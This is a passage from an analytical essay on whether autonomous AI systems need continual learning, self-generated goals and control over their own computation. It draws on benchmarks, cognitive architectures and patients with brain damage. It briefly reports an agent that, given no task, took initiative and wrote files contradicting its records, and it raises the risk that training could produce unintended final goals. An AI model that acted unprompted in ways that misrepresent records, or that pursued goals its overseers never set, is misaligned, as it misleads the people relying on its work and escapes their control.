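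Another case shows that the record doesn't have to be in the brain. In *Coping with Amnesia*, Wilson and colleagues (1997) describe J.C., a man with dense amnesia who gradually built up a system of written notes, alarms and recordings. He lived alone and was self-employed. He was unusual, but his case refutes the claim that nobody can live independently without normal memory for events. He is not an example of a person who learns nothing, though, because he must have learned the habit of consulting his system.

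### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current AI systems lack a more basic ability, since they "learn essentially *nothing*" after deployment. If conditions change, human experts have to collect new data and retrain the models, so learning is in effect outsourced to those experts. Larger training sets can't fully solve the problem, because real life keeps changing and producing cases that were not in the data.

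Their proposed design has three parts, which they compare with learning in children and animals. System A learns by observation, as infants do when they learn to recognise the sounds of their native language. It can learn from a great deal of data to predict what comes next, but it can't choose which data to seek, and it has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns by acting and observing the results, as a child does when learning to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it usually needs an enormous number of attempts.

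System A and System B could make up for each other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the world and a way to predict what an action will do, so that System B needs fewer attempts. System B can turn the head, move around or handle an object, and so collect more useful data for System A.

System M controls which of the other two systems should be learning or acting at any moment, but doesn't process images or move limbs itself. It monitors a few internal signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty and energy level, and opens or closes connections between the other two systems and a store of past episodes. For example, a large prediction error might make it switch from acting to exploring. Today, AI engineers make these decisions when they plan each stage of training. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System M's own rules should be fixed, as if by evolution,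 so their ideal learner would not rewrite everything about itself.

They describe this as a blueprint and have not built it. It shows how a machine might learn without engineers, but not that every autonomous machine must learn. They acknowledge that designers could calculate the best actions without any learning if the workings of the world were simple and fully known in advance.

One reply is that agents already learn from experience through long contexts and saved notes. In Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the researcher Parth Asawa counts these as two of three routes to continual learning; the third is changing the model's weights. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the system. "Essentially nothing" is accurate for a model's weights after release, but not for an agent that includes the model and its notes. *SCLATE* (2026), which compared ten models with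 various memory systems, supports counting both. Models differed so much in how they used the same memory that it recommends evaluating model, memory and surrounding software together. How well such agents learn then has to be measured.

### Agents whose weights stay frozen

The clearest measurements compare an agent that keeps its experience with a copy that starts afresh on each task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six domains, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. The tasks in each domain share a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working on them. In one domain, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with misleading column names and inconsistent price formats. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

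They score learning by normalized gain:

> gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 when reset each time and 0.55 when it keeps its experience has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole past conversation left in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it managed its own notepad instead. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 gained about as much as plain context (20.2% against 20.1%), and ACE, the most expensive memory system, gained only 8.6%. The best system learned most in sales prediction and in mapping radio channels, and hardly at all in poker, software or disease studies.

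In an example from Asawa's talk, one such agent was forecasting sales of bed frames. It guessed too high, then too low, and then went back to its first number instead of trying something in between. It still had access to the feedback but didn't combine the two results. Asawa expects changing the weights to work better in the long run, but the benchmark didn't test any system that learns that way.

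Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, found that the choice of tasks largely determines whether learning shows up. They built sequences in which later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. These sequences clearly distinguished better memory designs from worse ones, which ordinary sequences barely did. On ordinary sequences and unfamiliar tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes hurt performance. *ContinualSkillBench* used five sequences of 100 connected subtasks and found that working through them in order usually helped, but by widely varying amounts.

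Experience may also improve speed more than quality. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a series of machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, agents that had kept their experience were 24 points ahead of reset copies on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Most comparisons were single runs, so the final difference is too small to mean much, but the early lead is large.

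Ordinary work often doesn't require learning from one task to the next. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, had agents do up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 software repairs in one session. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well as when they started each task afresh, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average. All three did less work per task, partly because they reused scripts and knowledge of the code. Reuse could also carry mistakes forward. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, and later tasks reused it without checking whether there were more.

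When Froger and colleagues enlarged the context to a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), all three agents kept more of their history but still scored 4.3 to 15.1 points lower on software repairs than agents that started afresh. Training helped more. A smaller model trained in long sessions lost 6.0 points on a series of software repairs, while the same model trained on isolated tasks lost 21.9. The long sessions contained only assistant tasks, so training before use can improve how a system uses its experience later, even in a different kind of work.

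*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to the delegated worker's job. It has 120 tasks, each a series of five connected assignments. In one task, an agent works for a team that uses an old processor design. It must find which later fixes affect the team's chips, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check their security and write a list of known faults for customers. The best agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 47.67% of assignments when it received feedback and a second try, and finished all five in 28 of the 120 tasks. An agent fails an assignment if it misses even one of about 27 requirements, and assignments it never reaches also count as failures.

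Those 28 completed tasks show that a system can do connected professional work with frozen weights. But the agent ran for an average of only about half an hour per task, so the results don't show that frozen weights are enough for a job lasting six weeks. They also don't show how much the agent learned, because nobody ran a copy that forgot everything between tasks for comparison.

### Catastrophic forgetting

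Developers freeze weights partly because of catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of old abilities when a neural network learns something new. Researchers described it in 1989. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes.

Suppose a network has only two weights, both equal to 1. An old task requires their sum to be 2, and a new task requires the first weight to be 3. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, so the sum becomes 4 and the network fails the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both tasks, but training on the new task alone doesn't change the second weight, because the new task doesn't depend on it.

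*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) lists three common remedies. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which in this case would push the second weight towards −1. Regularisation penalises changes to the weights, especially those that mattered for old tasks. Distillation trains the updated network to give the same answers as the old one. Developers can also leave the main network alone and train a small set of extra weights for each new task.

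These methods reduce forgetting, but it isn't clear that anyone has solved it. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method he helped develop. That method mainly addresses a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, deep nonlinear networks, a class that includes language models, still struggled to keep adapting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests whether a model can store one fact after another, each in weights that earlier facts have already changed. It describes this process as little understood.

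Notes don't avoid the problem completely. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a lesson from one type of code repair could make an agent worse at another. An agent with one shared memory scored 0.008 lower on average than an agent that never updated its memory. With separate notes for each type of repair, the agent scored 0.063 higher than with shared memory. A bad note is also much easier to find and delete than a bad change to billions of weights.

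There is some evidence that notes can't fully replace changes to a model's weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) divides what a model learns between its instructions and its weights, so that the weights change less and the model forgets less. The instructions and the weights both contributed to the improvement on two kinds of task, but in mathematics almost all of it came from the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) concludes that some changes in the world require changing the weights, while outside aids are enough for others. In its tests, continued reinforcement learning was the best way to keep up with changing facts, although it was sensitive to noisy rewards.

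Developers might not let weights change during use even if forgetting were completely solved. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one particular set of weights. If the weights change, people can no longer rely on those checks, which the paper describes as a bigger drawback than the computation required.

### Which learning each system needs

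The verdicts differ more between kinds of learning than between systems.

| Kind of learning | Question-answering system | Delegated worker | Unattended explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before use | Needed in practice with known methods | Needed in practice with known methods | Needed in practice with known methods |
| Adapting to material in view | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Notes in outside storage | Not needed | A lasting record is needed unless someone else keeps it | A lasting record is needed, in notes or another form |
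| Changes to weights at run time | Not needed | Probably not needed | Not shown to be needed, but more plausible |

The delegated worker needs a lasting record because its job requires it to know, over six weeks, which papers it has read, which of them conflict and where each journal has moved its listings. If everything fits in its context, it may need no separate notes. If the employer keeps the record and gives it back each morning, the worker can start afresh every day. An employer who wants to leave the worker unattended needs one that keeps its own record, and an evaluator should test whether it can use that record after a site has changed.

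Nobody keeps a record for the explorer, so it must remember the cliffs, dead ends and good shelters it sees and take them into account later, when they are out of sight. Remembering them counts as learning because it makes later journeys safer. Any physically possible explorer needs to learn if its survival depends on facts that its makers did not know and that it can't observe again in time. It would not need to learn in a place so safe that cautious fixed rules were enough.

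The explorer may also have to change its weights, depending on what it encounters. It can write down the position of a cliff, but a new way of climbing loose gravel may be hard to put into words. A designer could instead let a few numbers in its motor controller adjust to the ground, which would also be lasting learning but wouldn't change a language model's weights. Nobody has shown that such adjustments would be enough for every skill the explorer might need, or built an explorer that could settle the question.

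## Testing the case for goal generation

An explorer that can learn still has to decide where to go and what to learn about. When people say that an autonomous system must generate its own goals, they may mean that it must set subgoals, which are steps towards a goal it already has, or choose its next task when several would serve that goal. Or they may mean that it must adopt new final goals, which nobody supplied and which it pursues for their own sake. An argument for one of these abilities often doesn't support the others.

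### From subgoals to final goals

The unattended explorer lands with orders to explore and survive. Suppose it sees a ridge across a valley. To reach it, the explorer has to find a way down, cross a stream bed and recharge in the sun before the climb. Its makers couldn't have listed these steps, because they didn't know about the ridge.

A robot could in principle do all this without representing any subgoals, just as AIXI climbs the slide by comparing totals, but there are soon too many sequences of moves to compare. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of 20 moves. A robot that picks three good waypoints splits the route into four legs of five moves, and has to compare only 4 × 4^5 = 4,096 sequences. A route planner can also shorten the search by merging all the paths that lead to the same spot, but this helps less when each path leaves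 the robot with a different battery level and different knowledge. An explorer with limited computing power therefore needs some way to break up a long search, and subgoals are the obvious one.

The need to choose tasks is easier to derive. The robot can't drive to the ridge and dig where it stands at the same time, and nobody is there to decide for it. Thórisson and Helgasson assigned this choice to resource management, which in their account also selects goals for what information to look for. But the choice can be made by a very crude rule, such as "Go to the nearest place you have not visited", which programmers could write before launch.

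The mission doesn't require new final goals, though. The robot recharges in order to climb, climbs in order to see the next valley, and looks at the valley because its makers told it to explore. However original these steps are, they all serve a goal that someone supplied. A robot that began arranging stones in circles for no further purpose would have a new final goal, and pursuing it would drain the battery.

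A vague order such as "Explore" is the hardest case for this distinction, because it leaves open whether to map a wide area or examine one cave closely, and how much danger a discovery is worth. If the makers don't specify these things, the robot has to decide, and its decision partly determines what it is ultimately trying to achieve. But it is still filling in the details of a goal that someone gave it. The makers could also decide themselves with a fixed rule, such as refusing any move with more than a 1% chance of destroying the robot.

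### Goal autonomy

Castelfranchi's "goal autonomy", which he raised against the 2012 review, concerns final goals. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) had already distinguished executive autonomy (freedom in how to pursue a goal) from motivational autonomy (having goals of one's own). The explorer clearly needs executive autonomy. In 2012 he described a system with goal autonomy as "self-interested", which is much more than the explorer's orders require.

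When Thórisson and Helgasson tentatively matched one of their own kinds of autonomy to his, they described it as autonomy from the designer or operator, which is a weaker property. The explorer is independent of its designers as soon as it loses contact with them, even if it only ever pursues the goals they gave it. Thórisson and Helgasson had also cited the Greek origin of "autonomy", "one who gives oneself their own law", and called their definition faithful to it. But their definition measures a system's performance against its high-level goals, regardless of who set them. They later required a fully autonomous system to make its own goals, but they never derived this requirement from anything the explorer has to do.

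*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) takes an intermediate view. It accepts that a designer or, metaphorically, nature sets the goals that drive any autonomous system, but reserves the word "agent" for systems that can develop further goals. In one example, an agent that has learned from its peers to crack open one kind of object starts trying to open other kinds. If it does this to find food, opening them is a new subgoal, so the definition is easier to meet than it may seem.

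### Curiosity as a reward

Engineers have built machines that choose what to do without anyone naming a task. The usual method is intrinsic motivation, in which a program rewards the agent for something about its own experience, such as meeting novel situations or learning, instead of for results in the world. One version rewards learning progress:

> r(t) = e(t − τ) − e(t)

Here e(t) is the agent's recent average error in predicting an activity's outcome, and τ is a fixed interval, so the reward r is how much that error has fallen over the interval.

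Suppose an exploring robot's prediction error stays at 0.05 on flat sand and at 0.90 in swirling dust, but has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40 over the past hour on a gravel slope. If the robot is rewarded for reducing its error, it gets nothing for the sand or the dust and 0.20 for the gravel, so it returns to the gravel until it has learned what it can. If it were rewarded for the error itself, it would stay in the dust permanently. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this failure in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They rewarded an agent for prediction errors and put it in a maze with a television. When the agent could change the channel, it explored the maze much more slowly. Without such distractions, agents of this kind made progress in many video games without receiving the score. Games suit them unusually well because designers tend to put new sights where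 a good player will find them.

Autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") go further by setting themselves explicit goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) surveys designs in which the agent picks a goal, such as reaching the top of a gravel bank, and tries to achieve it. The agent then checks the result against its own test of success, learns from the attempt and picks another goal. It may favour goals it is currently getting better at achieving.

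These agents show that no one has to specify each task, but they are weaker evidence about final goals. The agent treats the top of the bank as an end in itself while it climbs, but it chose that end because its programmers built in a preference for learning. In most such systems, researchers also determine which goals the agent can represent. The explorer could use this method to carry out an order to explore, and its makers would still have supplied the reason for exploring.

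### Patients who act only when prompted

People with auto-activation deficit start almost nothing on their own and often say their minds are empty, yet they can do a great deal when someone prompts them. The condition usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help select and start actions. One 19-year-old woman lay on a beach for hours and got badly sunburned because she didn't follow her umbrella's shade as it moved. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients with inertia and loss of drive but preserved intellectual function.

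*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had suffered strokes in this region. His verbal and performance IQ were normal and he wasn't depressed, but he scored 8 out of 12 on an apathy scale where scores above 4 are abnormal. He lost his job and then didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

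KD did a task in which a light changed from red to amber to green and he had to move his eyes to a target. The reward shrank rapidly after the light turned green, and people need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so he could earn much only by committing to the movement before the green light and risking a small fine for going too early. Healthy volunteers timed this gamble correctly on 21% of trials, but KD mostly waited for the green light and did so on only 2.2%. After one dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, his early movements rose from 14% of the first hundred trials to 43% of the last. Over the following months, a different drug, which acts on dopamine receptors, reduced his apathy in daily life.

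Schmidt's *Disconnecting force from money* found a similar gap between instructions and incentives in a study of grip strength. Patients with auto-activation deficit adjusted their grip to instructions as well as patients with Parkinson's disease did, and the two groups' skin reacted similarly to the sums of money on offer. But the patients with auto-activation deficit didn't squeeze harder for larger sums.

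KD still had an identifiable final goal. Returning to work mattered in his life, but it no longer got him to act. A drug restored much of his initiative without giving him any new aims. His case is therefore evidence about starting and choosing tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone needs to invent new final goals.

The most detailed scores come from LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues followed him for three years (*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, 2019). The table gives some of his results.

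| Test | Typical score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (reasoning with patterns) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence scale | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Words recalled later without help | 14 ± 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| The same, counting words recalled after a hint | 15 ± 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Correct ways of sorting cards that he found himself | 15 ± 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Card sorting with explicit cues | 23 ± 1 | 24 | 24 |

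LD reasoned about patterns as well as most people, and he could remember words and sort cards normally once someone gave him a hint. He did much worse when he had to start the search himself. He also had wider cognitive problems, so his case is not one of intact intelligence with only drive missing.

His recovery is more informative because it suggests that, at least in people, the ability to choose what to do next can recover separately from the ability to work out the steps. Between the second and third assessments, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, while most of his cognitive deficits remained. He began to choose films and go shopping regularly, but he still depended on other people to plan anything complicated.

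Kugele and Franklin held that a complete lack of autonomy is inconsistent with general intelligence. If intelligence means performing well when asked, these patients are good evidence against this claim. They are equally good evidence that performing well when asked is not enough for a person to live unaided. However, all of them had acquired their abilities over decades of ordinary life, when they still acted on their own initiative. Their cases therefore show something about what an intelligent system needs once it is running, but leave open whether it could have developed without any drive.

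Prompting doesn't restore everything, either. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the examiner says only "right" or "wrong", and the patient has to discover the sorting rule. One professor with auto-activation deficit had intact memory and high intellectual functioning, but hadn't found the first rule after 50 trials. Even when someone else sets a task, the solver sometimes has to work out much of the aim.

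### Games that do not state their aim

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI systems that consists entirely of such tasks. It is a set of small games, the third in the series of puzzle tests that Chollet began in 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has found out. To rule out luck, the designers checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first. People can solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

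Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model had reached 30.2% by late July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it writes. Its best result was 99.9%, in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

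At that same setting, preserving Astra's reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Its failures in the standard set-up therefore came mostly from losing earlier work, not from being unable to discover the aim. Some of the earlier progress may have come from practice. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than two rivals.

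The foundation calls one of the tested abilities "goal-setting" and originally defined it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without instructions. But the designers of each game had already decided what counts as winning, and ARC Prize notes that the games have closed-ended goals. The player has to infer the goal, which is impressive but different from producing one. On Mars, there was no hidden winning condition to find, so the explorer couldn't discover by experiment that it was meant to study the cave.

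### Choosing research problems

Research is a more open-ended test of whether machines can choose what to do. *TastyBench* distinguishes tactical taste, judgement about designing experiments and reading their results, from strategic taste, judgement about which problems are worth working on. Tactical taste mainly involves subgoals, while strategic taste mainly involves choosing tasks.

Judging a research proposal requires both kinds of taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The test has only 92 pairs, so 60% is about two standard errors above chance (50%). The test also measures agreement with current experts, who may be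 wrong about which proposals are good.

The researchers had also chosen the final goal, making AI safer. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that a model can choose well among ways to pursue a goal people gave it.

### Agents with nothing to do

Several researchers have given language-model agents no task, and the agents' behaviour depended heavily on the model and the instructions. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave ten mostly small or older models folders of realistic records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. The folders contained problems that an attentive employee might address, including overdue reviews and gaps in the data. The agents had up to 50 turns and instructions such as "Do what you want."

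The models read the records in 96.9% of these open-ended runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In about a third of the runs, they said they needed an instruction. When told to write a short summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs. Idleness is a reasonable response to "You have no assigned task", so a further trial provides stronger evidence. When prompted to "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", nine of the models named at least one of the problems in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%.

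They had therefore often noticed a suitable task without taking it up. Not all language models have this limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than most of the others, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs with the same prompt. But in 35% of the runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, so more initiative doesn't necessarily make an agent a better employee.

Stronger models did much more in an earlier experiment. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models three times each, in a loop that restarted the agent whenever it finished and let it keep notes. The agent carried out projects in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on its own thinking in four, and philosophised about its own nature in the other seven. In one project, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, moved on to a new search algorithm based on "negative pheromones", and finally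 found four bugs in code it had no way to run. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects, and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs produced philosophy.

The agent chose the topic of the ant project, but Szeider had in effect supplied the final goal, because the prompt described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and told it that it must choose what to explore. Instructions can also suppress activity. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) rarely started anything themselves, but the default instruction in their underlying software included the words "You have no independent goals". *OpenLife* also attributes this inactivity to inadequate machinery for long, self-directed work.

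*GenericAgent* (2026) comes closest to what an employer would want. When its user had been away for half an hour, a message triggered the agent, which chose maintenance jobs and carried them out overnight, though it had no say in what the jobs were for. A preset policy allowed it to inspect, report, build tools and make reversible changes, but not to publish, spend money or make destructive changes.

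### Science without a goal-seeker

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that developers should build highly capable systems that have no goals of their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part produces theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions by weighing what those theories imply. In simplified form:

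> P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory), summed over the theories

Suppose the data give one theory of a disease a probability of 0.7 and its rival 0.3. If a drug would work with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.2 under the second, the system calculates the drug's overall probability of working as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The calculation doesn't favour either outcome, and the system reports the result whether or not anyone would like it. People could also use the system to estimate how much an experiment would reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right, and then decide for themselves whether to run it.

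This proposal adds a design to the oracle argument. If it worked, it would be a counterexample to the claim that high intelligence requires final goals, and the safety case for it is attractive. But nobody has shown that such a system can match the best agents.

The main objection is that answering hard questions requires goal-directed search. Nobody can list every theory of a disease, so the system has to decide which theories to develop and which calculations are worth the time. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen similarly argued that a system that can choose its own data and computations should learn faster and answer better than one that can't, and that customers will prefer systems that act over systems that only advise. Users can also turn an adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some result and then carrying out the answer.

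The objection is strong for subgoals. A system that proves a long theorem with limited computation will almost certainly have to try intermediate results and drop those that lead nowhere. This partly supports Will Conner's view that general intelligence involves forming goals, even for an oracle. But the system is still trying to answer a question that someone asked. In the loop that turns an adviser into an agent, the user likewise supplies the result to aim for. Developers may find that training for hard search also produces final goals they never intended. That would be a serious danger and a reason for caution about the design, but it wouldn't show that the task requires a system to form its own final goals.

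### What each system has to choose

| Kind of goal generation | Question-answering system | Delegated worker | Unattended explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | Needed in practice for hard questions | Needed unless the employer gives every step | Needed in practice |
| Choice of the next task | Not needed; the user chooses | Needed within the job | Needed, though a crude rule may do |
| New final goals | Not needed | Not needed | Not shown to be needed |

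How much ability to choose tasks the worker needs depends on how much the employer delegates. A worker that maintains a survey has to decide whether to check a redesigned site or resolve a conflict between two papers first. If it waits for instructions, the survey will go out of date. It doesn't have to choose a new subject for the survey. If the employer asks it to find a worthwhile subject, it also needs strategic taste, but it is still serving the employer. An evaluator can test task choice by leaving a known problem in the worker's files, giving only a general instruction, and checking whether the worker deals with the problem correctly.

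The case for letting the explorer generate new final goals would be stronger if it could complete its orders. A robot told only to map one crater would have nothing to do afterward, and it might then be more useful if it found itself a new purpose. But "explore and survive" can't be completed like that. Even if a robot had narrower orders, its makers could add "then map the next crater" before launch.

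## Testing the case for control of computation, time and other resources

An explorer has only one computer and one battery for all its goals. Thórisson and Helgasson reasoned that its sensors deliver more data than it can process and that some threats leave little time to react, so it has to set priorities. They thought most architectures handled this badly. The designers of Soar, one of the oldest, assumed that it could always process all incoming data. When Soar doesn't know what to do next, it in effect stops acting until it has worked out an answer. Yet Allen Newell, who helped create Soar, included real-time operation among his own criteria for such designs, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos note in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016).

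Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the explorer needs half a second to process each one. After a minute, the camera has taken 600 pictures and the explorer has processed 120. If the explorer processes them in order, it is working from a picture that is 48 seconds old, and it keeps falling further behind. If it always processes the latest picture next and discards the rest, its information is never much more than a second old.

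The second rule sets a priority, but it takes one line of code and ignores what the pictures show. The overload argument alone doesn't justify anything more. The explorer needs a better rule if the pictures it discards sometimes matter more than the ones it keeps, for example if only one of its several cameras faces a cliff. "Watch the camera that faces the way you are driving" would help. Programmers could write that in advance too, but even this rule makes processor use depend on the situation.

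### The value of more thought

Thinking longer usually improves a decision but also delays it. The value of computation is the expected gain from more thought minus the loss from the delay. Suppose stones start sliding towards the explorer, and it has to choose which way to drive. Each second of delay lowers its prospects by 0.04.

| Seconds of thought | Chance of success before counting delay | Cost of delay | Net value |
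|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Of these options, the explorer should think for four seconds. The first four seconds add 0.25 to its chance of success and carry a penalty of 0.16, while the next four add only 0.05 for the same penalty.

Deciding how long to think also takes time. If all slides were like this one, the makers could do the calculation themselves and program the robot to think for four seconds. Suppose instead that half of all slides are easy, with a 0.90 chance of success however long the robot thinks. Always acting at once then has an average value of 0.75, and always thinking for four seconds has an average of 0.715. A robot that could instantly tell easy slides from hard ones, and thought only about the hard ones, would average 0.795. That is 0.045 better than always acting at once, but a delay of little more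 than a second would cancel the advantage. A robot that needs two seconds to tell the slides apart would therefore do better to act at once on all of them.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a general account of this problem in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, published in 1995. AIXI's computation is free, but Russell and Subramanian ask which program is best for a particular machine:

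> l* = the program l, among all those machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

V is the expected score of program l when it runs on M in the environments E. A program that always finds the right action, but too late, scores badly. An agent that runs l* has bounded optimality, meaning no other program would do better on the same machine.

One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine. If the machine has the same amount of time for each letter, the best program may be one that always runs the most accurate reading procedure that finishes in time, in which case the designers have already done all the resource control.

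An unpredictable deadline makes less difference than we might expect. Suppose a fast procedure takes one second and is right 60% of the time, while a slow one takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time. The deadline is equally likely to be two or seven seconds. The fast procedure alone succeeds 60% of the time, and the slow one only 45%, because it can't finish in two seconds. Running the fast one first and then the slow one succeeds 75% of the time. Programmers use the term "anytime algorithm" for a method that always has some answer ready and improves it if time allows. According to Thórisson and Helgasson, Wang recommended such methods for intelligent systems instead of managing tasks by deadline.

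Bounded optimality therefore doesn't require a system to reason about its own reasoning. The explorer's makers also can't use bounded optimality to choose which program to install, because the best program depends on E, and they don't know where the robot will land. They can still prepare the robot for a range of places. But if the best use of the processor differs between those places, and the robot can only learn where it is from its observations, a good program's use of the processor has to depend on those observations.

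### How machines set priorities

Ikon Flux, an architecture built to develop its own code, contains far more programs than it can run at once. It continually rates its data and programs by importance, and processes a piece of data only if both the data and at least one program that accepts it are rated highly enough. When the computer is overloaded, Ikon Flux leaves the least important work undone. Thórisson and Helgasson rated this approach highly in 2012 but noted that Ikon Flux had not yet been thoroughly evaluated.

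In NARS, Wang's reasoning system, each task has an urgency, which fades over time, and a durability, which determines how fast it fades. Suppose one task starts with an urgency of 0.9 that halves every minute, and another starts at 0.6 and halves every ten minutes. After two minutes, their urgencies are about 0.23 and 0.52, so the second now gets more processor time. NARS sets these values itself for the tasks it derives, but users or designers set them for the original ones. This works well for a lasting goal such as survival, but less well when several people each give the system a job and all mark their jobs as urgent.

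A system can select information without controlling its resources. LIDA, another architecture in the 2012 review, can learn what to attend to, but it selects one group of data per cycle whether its processor is busy or idle.

Today's reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, have at most partial control over how much they think. Training shapes how long a model tends to reason, users or developers choose a level of effort, and the model may decide how much to think within that level. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared such settings in eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 when it chose how much to think at the maximum setting, and 49 with a fixed budget of 20,000 tokens. This difference doesn't show that the model's choices helped, because the maximum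 setting may have allowed more thought.

Surrounding software also manages the model's memory. In ARC Prize's puzzle games, preserving GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning between moves raised its score and cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to $19,000.

Whether control of computation, time and other resources belongs to the system depends on where the system's boundary is. A timer in the delegated worker's software tools is part of its resource control, but an employer who sets the level of effort for each assignment is outside the boundary. The system and a person shared control in one Anthropic test with a robot dog, where a researcher approved each move to the next task and the model chose how much to think at the maximum setting.

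Outside control can replace the system's own only if it arrives in time. An employer who answers one message a day can decide which journals the system should spend most of the week on, but can't decide whether it should abandon a search that has been stuck for ten minutes. Nobody outside the explorer can decide how long it should think about a rockslide, although its makers could install a rule for that before launch.

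### People who spend too long on one task

*Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man*, a 1991 paper by Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, describes three people with damage to the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception. Two also did well on tests meant to detect frontal damage.

One of the tests the patients failed lasted 15 minutes and had six parts, two each for describing a journey, doing arithmetic and naming pictures. None of the parts was difficult, but there wasn't enough time to finish them all, so the patients had to stop each one early to attempt all six. Another test sent them to a shopping street with eight errands, such as buying a loaf of bread, finding out several facts and being in a certain place 15 minutes after the start. All three patients had severe difficulties on both tests and typically spent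 too long on individual tasks.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients had trouble returning to an earlier intention when nothing in front of them signalled it. Unlike the people with auto-activation deficit, who had trouble starting, these patients started readily but didn't switch.

Their results are good evidence that a person can answer hard questions well and still manage time badly. They are weaker evidence about machines, which may have other ways to switch between parts of a task. A simple program can interrupt a machine every two minutes, and a machine with enough processors could work on all six parts at once.

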